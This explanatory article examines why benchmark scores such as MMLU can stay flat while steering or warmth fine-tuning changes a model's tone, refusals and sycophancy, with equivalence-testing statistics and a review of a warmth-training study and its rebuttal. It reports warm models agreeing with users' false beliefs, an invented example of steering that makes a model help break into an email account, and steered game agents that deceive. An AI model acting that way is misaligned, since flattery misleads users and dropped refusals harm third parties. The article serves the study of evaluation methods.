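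An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that nothing changed. Before running the check, the researcher states the largest harmless change, perhaps 2 points in either direction. The researcher then computes a 90% interval for the change and declares the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies within that margin. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, one against a larger loss and one against a larger gain, each with a 5% error rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) applies this procedure to techniques for running models faster, with a margin of 0.3 points on a judge's rating scale.

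*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses the rate at which two models disagree to plan the size of such a test. With a flip rate of 10%, the 90% interval is ±4.0 points for 171 questions and ±2.2 points for 570. Both samples are too small to pass a two-point equivalence test, even if the two models got the same score. With 1,710 questions the interval is ±1.3 points, so an observed change of up to 0.7 points would pass. An edit with no true effect on accuracy would need about 2,100 questions to have an 80% chance of passing.

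*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) works within this limit when comparing models on questions from the American law school admission test. It tests for equivalence within two points on a set of 1,037 questions, but reports only significance tests on a set of 77, which is too small to support a claim of equivalence.

Among the trait editing studies, Cao and colleagues' result holds up fairly well by this standard. Their lowest score on 1,710 questions was half a point below the unsteered model's. The edit passes a two-point test if 10% of answers flipped, because the 90% interval then runs from −1.8 to +0.8 points, but it fails if 20% flipped, because the interval widens to −2.3 to +1.3.

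A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant gaps between the two languages for four models. The gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the benchmark's margin of 10, so it classed the versions as equivalent in difficulty. That margin may suit puzzles sorted into broad difficulty bands. If the same margin were used on MMLU, an edit that lowered a model's score by several points could be treated as having left it unchanged.

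Researchers should choose the margin before they see the results, because the verdict can depend on it. Otherwise someone who observes a loss of 1.8 points can decide that 2 points is harmless. Kaplan recommends also reporting the smallest margin that a result would pass, so that readers can see how large a change the result leaves possible and judge it by their own standards. For Cao and colleagues' lowest score, that margin would be 1.8 points at a flip rate of 10%. Kaplan's own study relies on this approach because it did not fix its reference margins before taking the measurements.

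### One score, two arguments

Researchers use flat MMLU scores to support two different claims. Those who introduce a steering or editing method cite a flat score as evidence that the edit is harmless. Those who audit edited models and find a harmful shift, such as weaker refusals, cite it as evidence that the shift is a real change in disposition and not a result of damaged general capabilities.

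An unchanged score can't show that an edit is harmless, because harmlessness covers behavior that exam questions never test. A larger sample can't fix this. Even if a researcher ran all 14,079 MMLU questions and no answers flipped, they would know only that the edit had preserved every right answer on MMLU.

Auditors draw a weaker conclusion from the same score. They have already measured the change in behavior directly, and they use MMLU to test one rival explanation, that the edit made the model generally incompetent. If it had, the model's exam answers should have got worse too, so an unchanged score makes incompetence a less likely cause. This use of the score is sounder than treating it as evidence that the edit is harmless. It also counts against the claim of harmlessness, because every audit that succeeds this way has found an edit that changed important behavior without changing the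 MMLU score.

The auditors' argument still depends on the score really being flat. The honesty steering experiments show what can go wrong. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes a version of the game Among Us in which two impostors win by deceiving the other players. Steering only the impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 80% with StMP and to 95% with StTP. The paper credits honesty for both increases, arguing that neither method measurably reduces capability.

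That reasoning is plausible for StMP, which lowered the model's MMLU score by about 3 points. It is much weaker for StTP, which lowered the score by 16 points with the same honesty direction on the same model. An impostor that plays badly will also lose more often, whether or not it is honest. The extra wins against StTP's impostors could therefore come from greater honesty, poorer play or both.

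Auditors also need to check the writing, since Izawa and colleagues' models kept their MMLU scores after their text had broken down. If an edited model answers a dangerous request with nonsense, a scorer that looks only for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would record a failure to refuse. An unchanged MMLU score would then seem to confirm that the model had become more willing to do harm. Reading a sample of the replies would reveal the mistake.

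## Why can tone, values and refusals change while test scores do not?

An edit can change how a model treats its users without changing its benchmark scores, for at least seven reasons. Some concern what the benchmark asks, what form the answer takes and the context in which the question appears. Another is how narrowly the model favors one response over another. The rest come from how researchers design experiments and choose tests. Several of these reasons follow directly from the design of a test or experiment, while others are plausible but only partly supported by evidence.

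### Exam questions don't ask for opinions, refusals or comfort

Suppose one user asks a chatbot how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, another asks whether the rich pay too much tax, and a third says their dog died this morning. An edit could greatly change the replies about tax and the dog without affecting the MMLU score, because MMLU contains only questions with a correct answer. Anyone can confirm this by reading the test, without running an experiment.

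MMLU touches on values in one subject, moral scenarios. Each question describes two short scenes, and the model must identify any in which the narrator does something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. This tests whether the model recognizes wrongdoing, so a model could get full marks and still help a user plan a fraud.

The same subject also provokes refusals. Wang, Ma and colleagues read Llama 2 7B Chat's written answers in *My Answer is C* (2024) and found that it refused every moral scenarios question. An edit that weakened this model's refusals could therefore raise its MMLU score, which a retention check would record as an improvement. The usual letter-based scoring would not reveal the refusals.

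### A single letter has no tone

Suppose an edit makes a model gush. If a user asks how many integers there are from 25 to 100 inclusive, the model may now open with "What a wonderful question!" before it gets to 76. On MMLU, it still gives option B the highest probability, and the test doesn't collect the words that the edit changed.

The answer letter a model gives the highest probability can also differ from the answer in the text it writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared the two in six chat models, after telling them to reply to MMLU questions with a single letter. The table shows four of the models.

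| Model | Letter and text disagree | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |

For Mixtral, first-token letter probabilities and written answers gave nearly the same accuracy but disagreed on one question in eleven. One cause of such mismatches is that chat models often begin with a word like "Sure", so the letter probabilities describe a reply the model would not have written. *Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that written answers generally score higher on MMLU than first-token letters do.

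The gap can be wider for opinions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B the 62 propositions of a popular political quiz, both as multiple-choice questions and as open-ended tasks, such as writing a blog post that takes a clear stance. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text, and neither model showed the opposite pattern on any proposition.

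Both experiments used unedited models. They demonstrate that a letter is a poor guide to what a model will write, but they don't show what happens when someone edits it. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested that by applying Panickssery and colleagues' steering method to four models with seven or eight billion parameters. Raj chose steering strengths that worked on two-option questions, and then had another model rate free-text replies from 0 to 4 for the steered behavior:

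| Behavior | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended, but steering towards refusal didn't increase refusals, and hallucination rose slightly in whichever direction the model was steered. Llama 3.1 also failed to stop writing in 12 of the 288 comparisons, which two-option questions could not have revealed.

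Multiple choice may still be good enough for choosing a steering method, even if it misjudges what a particular edit does to text. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares several ways of computing a steering direction, and the same method did best on most datasets in both multiple choice and text generation. The question remains fairly open because most steering research relies on multiple choice, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out.

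### Nobody taking MMLU is upset

Compare two ways of asking the same thing:

- How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100?
- I've been up all night revising and I'm close to tears. There are 75 numbers in the list 25, 26, …, 100, right?

The correct answer is 76 in both cases. But in the second message the user is distressed and believes the answer is 75, and a model that has become more agreeable might well confirm it. MMLU contains only the first kind of question. The next section describes experiments in which models trained to be warmer made more errors when feelings and false beliefs were added to factual questions.

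The wording of a prompt also affects how unedited models respond. Röttger and colleagues varied how hard their prompts pressed for an answer, and one version included the threat "or I will lose my job". The Llama 2 models picked an option after a plain instruction but stopped complying when the prompt mentioned such consequences, while one version of GPT-3.5 gave more usable answers under more pressure. GPT-3.5 also agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

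The strength of a steered trait also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes steering models towards writing styles and then having them write summaries and emails. A tweet-like style came out much stronger in these tasks than in the setting used to build the steering direction, while a second-person narrative style carried over poorly. If the intended trait varies this much between tasks, the side effects of steering plausibly do too, and a test in one setting where they are weak would miss some of them.

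### The same push can flip a refusal and leave an answer alone

A model chooses its next token by giving every candidate a score, called a logit. In the simplest picture, the logit of token t is w_t · h, where h is the final activation and w_t is a fixed list of numbers for that token. The lead of token a over token b is then

lead = (w_a − w_b) · h

Steering adds αv to h, so it changes the lead by

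change = α (w_a − w_b) · v

The change depends on how closely the steering direction v lines up with the difference between the two tokens, so the same edit can cause a large change for one pair of tokens and a tiny one for another.

In an invented example, the correct letter on the question about the list leads its nearest rival by 2.0. On a request for help getting into an ex-partner's email account, the first word of a refusal leads the first word of a helpful reply by 1.0. Each unit of steering lowers the first lead by 0.1 and the second by 1.0, and the researcher sets α to 2. The probabilities below count only the two competing tokens, so a lead of L gives the leading token a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L).

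| Decision | Lead before | Change | Lead after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct letter over its rival | 2.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 88% | 86% |
| Refusing over complying | 1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 73% | 27% |

The exam answer stays the same, but the model now usually helps with the break-in. The refusal flips as soon as α passes 1, while the exam answer would not change until α reached 20. At any strength between those values, a retention check on this exam question would show no change.

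Leads vary across real exam questions. If this edit pushed all the right answers the same way, it would overturn any with a lead below 0.2. Dutta and colleagues found that right answers tend to have wide leads, so such close calls may be uncommon among them. The edit would also turn some close wrong answers right, which would offset part of the loss.

The calculation holds only if someone adds the direction just before the model computes its logits. Researchers usually steer a middle layer, and the later layers then transform the added direction nonlinearly. Even so, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives the calculation some support. Steering tended to work for concepts whose direction, when converted directly into logits, put a high weight on the target token. A measure of this kind correlated with steering success at 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

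That makes the mechanism plausible. Demonstrating it for trait edits would require measuring the leads on both exam answers and refusals in the same edited model. If the explanation is right, refusals of borderline requests should flip first and refusals of blatant ones last.

### PERSONA-FLOW barely steers during MMLU

*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes PERSONA-FLOW, a system that automatically adjusts a model's Big Five traits from one reply to the next. Before each reply, the model uses a description of its character and the user's message to predict a coefficient between −2 and +2 for each trait. The system discards coefficients between −0.5 and 0.5, adds up the remaining trait directions and steers the reply with the total.

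In one example, a public defender with a court deadline has to turn down a team lunch. The system added 1.0 of the "dependable" direction and subtracted 1.0 of "outgoing" and 0.5 of "compassionate". The unsteered character thanked the colleague and said she was swamped, while the steered one said she would pass this time because she had urgent case files. Across 800 such scenarios and six models, a judge preferred the steered replies 73% to 91% of the time.

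Feng and colleagues then checked for side effects on MMLU and TruthfulQA:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 71% | 70% | 63% | 66% |
| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 66% | 67% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 64% | 64% | 53% | 53% |

The paper reports that the predicted coefficients on MMLU were near zero. The system discards coefficients below 0.5, so the model presumably answered most of these questions without steering. The MMLU columns therefore come close to comparing each model with itself. The TruthfulQA results are more informative because the system did increase steering along the "dependable" direction on that benchmark.

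The flat MMLU score does describe the system as a whole. Someone who asks PERSONA-FLOW an exam question will get more or less the original model, and leaving unrelated inputs alone is part of containment. But the score doesn't measure how the trait directions affect a model's knowledge or judgment while they are active, as they were in the conversation about lunch.

Feng and colleagues ran a separate safety test with steering always on. They added one trait direction at a time, with a coefficient of 1.0, to the larger Qwen model and gave it the harmful requests in AdvBench. The harmful compliance rate was 25.3% without steering, 29.8% with the "inventive" direction, 29.1% with "careless", and 20.5% with "consistent", which stands for a preference for routine and tradition. Some of these differences may be noise.

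These AdvBench rates come from fixed steering and the MMLU scores from adaptive steering, so together they do not prove that refusals change while knowledge holds steady. A valid comparison would require running MMLU with the same fixed coefficient.

### When the score picks the coefficient

Suppose a researcher tries four steering strengths and sees MMLU fall by 0.3, 0.8, 2.5 and 7 points. They choose the second strength because it lowers the score by less than a point, and then report that the edit lowers the score by less than a point. This is true, but it was guaranteed by how they chose the strength. The experiment could still show how much the behavior changes at that strength.

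Choosing a strength this way is sensible, and Anthropic's feature steering experiments, covered in a later section, also used MMLU to choose a working range. The flat score is misleading only if readers take it as evidence that the method preserves capabilities in general. The score may not stay flat if a developer strengthens the edit beyond the chosen range.

Selecting an edit also inflates its score on the questions used to select it, since an edit can pass partly by luck. Raj measured this by splitting the questions. For each of 56 combinations of model, behavior and steering direction, Raj looked for the coefficient that changed behavior most while keeping the loss within a fixed limit on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the likely continuation of an everyday scene. The whole confidence interval for the loss had to stay within the limit. Raj then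 froze the coefficient and tested it on new questions.

| Largest loss allowed | Combinations with a usable coefficient | Still within the limit, with the behavior changed, on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

All 24 edits passed the one-point limit on the original questions. On new items, 23 still changed the behavior, but only 9 kept their benchmark scores within the limit. Raj notes that some of the failures may reflect sampling uncertainty. With 1,500 new MMLU questions and a flip rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about 1.6 points, so even an edit with no measured loss would fail a one-point limit.

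The selection did not guarantee that an edit would pass on the new questions, so a pass is evidence of retention, at least for the three tests involved.

### Adding ARC or GSM8K may add less than it seems

Researchers often support an MMLU result with further tests, such as ARC and GSM8K. An ARC question might be about which material conducts heat best, and a GSM8K question might be about how much a baker earns from 12 loaves at $3 and 5 at $4. Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others, even though the subjects differ.

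Factor analysis measures this overlap by looking for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh applied it to 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and they concluded that many benchmarks measure much the same thing. An earlier analysis of 12 tests, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found a general factor that accounted for 65.6%. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) describes a similar pattern in models without chat training, where the main component is roughly a weighted average of all the scores.

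The number of factors is less certain. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) argues for three, corresponding to comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Its sample was only 29 models, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a review of such analyses.

*Benchmark correlations*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. Part of this correlation comes from the wide spread of the models' release dates, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one.

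These correlations all come from comparing different models, while a retention check compares two versions of the same model. Taller people tend to weigh more, but someone who loses weight doesn't get shorter. Larger models with more training get better at most things together, but an edit makes no such general change, so it could hurt one ability and spare the rest.

How likely that is depends on why the scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that a single underlying ability may raise every score, or that developers may be working on many separate abilities at once. The article finds weak evidence for separate abilities in a second, much smaller pattern, which it calls "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Models high on this pattern are relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively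 weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

Raj's experiment gives more direct evidence about edits. The coefficients chosen under the three-point limit protected scores on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, but accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10.2 points. Each model answered only 64 GSM8K questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average shows a loss that did not show up on the other three tests. This may be because GSM8K requires several lines of written working, where a small early error can make the final answer wrong.

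The case that these benchmarks are redundant is therefore strong when comparing models but only plausible for edits. It is more convincing for ARC, which resembles MMLU in format and content, than for GSM8K.

Neither test measures a model's dispositions, and neither do some tests whose names suggest they do. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models and computed that score's rank correlation with a range of safety tests. It arranged every safety test so that a higher score means safer behavior.

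| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 29% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding prejudiced guesses | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
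| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA look like capability tests. A developer who adds TruthfulQA to a retention check, as Feng and colleagues did, may be checking general knowledge a second time. Bias tests correlate only weakly with capability. Sycophancy correlates strongly with it, but in the undesirable direction, since more capable models were more sycophantic.

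Ren and colleagues suggest that the difference may be between knowing what is right and being inclined to do it, but they warn against trusting that distinction without measurement. Their correlations are again across models, so they don't show how much an edit would change a model's sycophancy. They are still a reason to measure sycophancy separately, because capability and good behavior didn't rise together even in ordinary development.

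### Wouldn't a large change in values leave a trace?

One could object that the same circuits (groups of components that carry out a computation together) may be used for both moral judgment and exam reasoning. A large shift in values should then change some exam answers, and an unchanged score would be decent evidence that no large shift had occurred.

Edits to dispositions do often affect general ability. In Raj's experiment, steered models got worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, and the damage grew with the strength of the steering (rank correlation 0.82). Panickssery and colleagues' refusal direction also lowered MMLU scores.

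But the trace may be too small to change accuracy. In the invented example, the edit lowered the correct letter's lead from 2.0 to 1.8, which would show up in recorded probabilities but not in a count of right answers. The objection is therefore a better reason to record probabilities than to trust an unchanged score.

A small change inside the model can cause a large change in behavior. If the model is almost as likely to answer a request as to refuse it, a small internal change is enough to switch its response, and a change that small may barely affect its test answers.

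Shared machinery is a poor predictor of the size of a side effect. Raj steered one behavior and measured another for every pair of the seven behaviors, at several depths in each model. When two steering directions were similar, steering one behavior tended to move the other the same way, though the correlation was only 0.29. The amount of overlap between the directions barely predicted how far the other behavior moved, with a correlation of 0.04. These behaviors were all dispositions, such as sycophancy and refusal, and the link between a disposition and exam reasoning may be different. But if overlap can't predict how much steering refusal will change sycophancy, pointing to shared circuits in general can't establish that a change in values would show up on MMLU.

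## What happened when models were trained to be warmer?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether training five language models to sound friendlier would also change their answers (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, April 2026). Most of the warm models kept their MMLU scores but gave more wrong answers to factual and medical questions, particularly when the user sounded sad or already believed something false. Six months later, another team argued that the training data, more than the warmth, had caused the extra errors.

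### How the models became warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues selected 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies from ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style, adding empathy, reassurance and the informal manner of a close friend while keeping the facts and meaning. The sample covered six kinds of request in equal numbers. One kind was requests that ChatGPT had refused, which they included so that the training would not accidentally teach the models to stop refusing.

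The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-4o. To measure warmth, they used the older model GPT-2 to compare how likely a reply would be after words like "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the new replies warmer.

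The test questions came from four sets:

- TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions (500 used)
- TruthfulQA, which invites common falsehoods (500)
- MedQA, questions from medical exams (500)
- Disinfo, questions about conspiracy theories and hoaxes (125)

The models replied in free text, and GPT-4o marked each reply against the known answer. A press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, gives the example of a user who believes that Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that Hitler killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model called the question an intriguing piece of history and said that declassified documents supported the claim.

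### Errors rose most with sadness and false beliefs

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set. After warmth training, errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. To get a single average, Ibrahim and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁ · warm + (effect of question set) + (effect of model)

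Here p is the probability of a wrong answer, and "warm" is 1 for a warm model and 0 for an original. They estimated β₁ at 0.43, which means a warm model's odds of an error were about 1.5 times the original's. An error rate of 20%, for example, would become about 28%. The average increase in error rate was 7.43 percentage points.

The researchers then added a sentence or two to the same questions. Some additions expressed an emotion, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately." Others described the user's relationship with the chatbot or said how much depended on the answer. In half of the conditions, the user also stated a false belief, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals when both received the same messages.

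| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A relationship with the chatbot | 6.6 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief, across all contexts | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models also made more errors when users expressed false beliefs, so the 11 points measure how much more often the warm models agreed with the user.

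The sadness figure is an average, and the effect varied by model. The appendix to an earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) gives the results for each one. Sadness widened the gap for three of the five models, Qwen and both Llama models, but narrowed it from 15.1 to 9.2 points for Mistral and from 4.1 to 2.3 for GPT-4o. Qwen's gap of 20.8 points pulls the average up.

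### Where does "10 to 30 points" come from?

According to the abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 points higher, although the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. The appendix to the 2025 version helps reconcile these figures by breaking the results down into 90 combinations of five models and 18 kinds of message, each averaged over the four question sets. The gap was at least 10 points in about a third of the combinations, nearly all involving Mistral or Qwen. The gaps ranged from a quarter of a point, for the smaller Llama on plain questions, to 27.5 points, for Qwen with a sad user who held a false belief. The largest gap listed for GPT-4o is 8.1 points.

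So the headline describes the worse combinations. Someone asking how much warmth training hurt answers to an ordinary question should use 7.4.

The press coverage added a second confusion, between per cent and percentage points. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026) repeats the range in percentage points, while Rocher and colleagues' release says "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, 30 per cent more mistakes means 26 wrong answers, and an increase of 30 points means 50. The average relative increase in the study was about 60 per cent, so the range in per cent understates the result, and the range in points overstates the typical case.

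### The retention check ranked the models almost backwards

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench to see whether the training had damaged the models in general. The table combines those results, from the 2025 appendix, with the change in accuracy on the four conversational question sets.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K change | AdvBench refusals, change | Plain questions, change | Sad user with false belief, change |
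|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32B | 81.7% | 82.9% | +0.1 | −0.3 | −9.7 | −27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 70.5% | 70.5% | −2.7 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −13.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 83.4% | 83.3% | −0.4 | −1.9 | −4.8 | −10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 82.2% | +0.8 | −0.2 | −4.1 | −6.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 63.8% | 55.2% | −1.9 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −15.1 |

Sampling error can't explain the flat scores, because the confidence intervals for MMLU extend only about a point either side. Mistral's MMLU score did not change, but the model lost more on plain questions than any other. Qwen's score rose, but the model had the largest loss in the study. The smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU but almost nothing on plain questions. A developer who used MMLU to choose the safest of these five edits would have picked Qwen. Five models are too few to show that the two measures generally move in opposite directions, but they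 are enough to show that the measures need not move together.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that small models may lose capability more easily during fine-tuning. But the smaller Llama's score on plain questions held steady, so its lower MMLU score may instead reflect how the test was scored. Ibrahim and colleagues searched each reply for a recognizable answer, so a chatty reply could have lost marks on a question the model could answer. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoided multiple-choice safety tests because warmth training makes models worse at keeping to the required answer format. GPT-4o's loss of 2.1 points is probably real, since its two confidence intervals do not overlap, although Ibrahim and colleagues describe its performance as comparable.

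AdvBench refusals stayed within two points of their original level. But when Cheung and Yang used the same warm-rewriting recipe on four small models, two became easier to jailbreak.

In the appendix, Ibrahim and colleagues also counted replies containing phrases such as "I cannot" or "as an AI". In 14,000 replies to medical questions, the larger Llama gave 633 such replies before warmth training and 50 afterwards, and the smaller one gave 708 before and 56 afterwards. These two models had largely stopped declining medical questions, a change that AdvBench missed because they still refused its harmful requests as often as before.

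That change also affects the error rates, because Ibrahim and colleagues excluded refusals from the calculation for every set except Disinfo. Some of the Llama models' new medical errors may be answers to questions that the original models had declined to answer. This could explain at most about five points on MedQA for the two Llama models, and very little for the other three models, whose refusal counts hardly changed.

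### Why did MedQA fall when MMLU mostly held?

Subject matter is an unlikely reason. MMLU includes professional medicine, and TriviaQA is a test of facts. But the researchers asked and marked the questions differently:

| | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Exam style | Word problem | Trivia | Exam case reworded as a question about a relative |
| Answer | A choice in a set format | Written steps and a number | Free text | Free text |
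| Marking | Automatic search for the answer | Automatic search for the answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Randomness in word choice (temperature) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average change in accuracy | −1.9 | −0.8 | −4.9 | −8.6 |

Free text can't be the whole explanation, because the models also wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K and their scores held up. The rewording of MedQA may matter more. An exam case about a 15-year-old boy became a question about "my brother, a 15-year-old", which a warm model could answer with sympathy. In one sample reply, the warm Qwen model first sympathized with a husband about his wife's difficult time, then tentatively suggested bipolar disorder. But accuracy also fell on the trivia questions, which were not reworded this way.

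The marking probably did not cause the gap. GPT-4o had instructions to accept a reply if any part of it matched the correct answer, which should favor long-winded replies. On a sample, it agreed with one human rater 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time. The higher temperature could matter if warmth training had made the models assign a lower probability to the right answer, since more randomness would then cause more errors.

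Because all these features changed together, the study can't show which one brought out the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues leave the question open. Testing the same models on the same MedQA questions in both styles, with the same marking and temperature, would do much to answer it.

### Was warmth to blame, or fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training data, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several further checks, including one on reply length. The warm models wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters compared with 877. Shorter replies contained more errors, but the effect was only 0.32 points per 100 characters. After they adjusted for length, warmth training still raised errors by 6.99 points.

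A more important check was to train cold versions of the larger Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with direct, concise and unemotional replies. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 version, GPT-4o produced these replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual errors that the warm rewriting introduced should therefore also appear in the cold replies.

The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that warmth probably caused the warm models' extra errors, rather than the training process or the conversations.

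The researchers also tested models without warmth training by asking for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training. On plain questions, the same warm prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy by 4.1 points but raised the larger Llama's by 4.4, so warmth does not always reduce accuracy.

### The same conversations without the warmth

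*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that separating the effect of the warm rewriting from the effect of the conversations themselves requires a neutral baseline, a model trained on the same data with the replies unchanged. If that training does as much harm, the likely cause is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the tasks used to test the model. ShareGPT consists of long, wandering chats, while most benchmarks consist of separate, precise questions.

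They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models of about eight billion parameters on it. The no-tone version kept ChatGPT's original replies, and the warm version rewrote them using Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions. A third, adaptive version matched the tone to the request, such as warm for personal troubles and direct for mathematics.

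Their suite had 11 datasets and 6,716 questions, covering mathematics, logic, programming, factual knowledge, medicine, honesty, sycophancy, safety and counseling. It did not include MMLU. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, on seven of the tests.

| Test | Llama 3.1, no-tone | Llama 3.1, warm | Qwen3, no-tone | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek-R1, no-tone | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
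| GSM8K | −14 | +2 | +1 | −3 | −27 | −23 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0 | −3 | −6 | −5 | −8 | −1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1 | +4 | −13 | −13 | −2 | +3 |
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

On the three tests used in both studies (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA), accuracy across the three models fell by an average of 6.3 points with no-tone training and 5.9 with warm training, so warmth did not add to the average loss. It may have hurt particular models, since Llama and Qwen3 each lost four more points on TriviaQA after training on warm replies than after training on the originals. But the test has only 500 questions, and it requires an exact match, so a chatty reply could lose marks even if it contained the right answer.

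Part of the 14- and 27-point drops on GSM8K may reflect changes in how the models set out their answers, so the models may have lost less mathematical ability than the scores suggest. Shi and colleagues asked for a bare number in a set format, and Llama scored only 39% before warmth training. The same model scored 77% in Ibrahim and colleagues' test, which had it work through the problem in writing. A warm system prompt alone raised the score in Shi and colleagues' test to 65%, which they attribute to the prompt's detailed instructions helping the model organize its reasoning.

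In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues replaced ShareGPT with 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. After warm training on these, GSM8K scores stayed within a point for Llama and DeepSeek, and within four for Qwen3. That supports their view that mismatched data caused much of the harm. But this training also did less to make the models warmer, and a weaker edit would be expected to do less damage. Llama's empathy score for counseling replies, on a five-point scale, rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after warm ShareGPT training, and Qwen3's fell.

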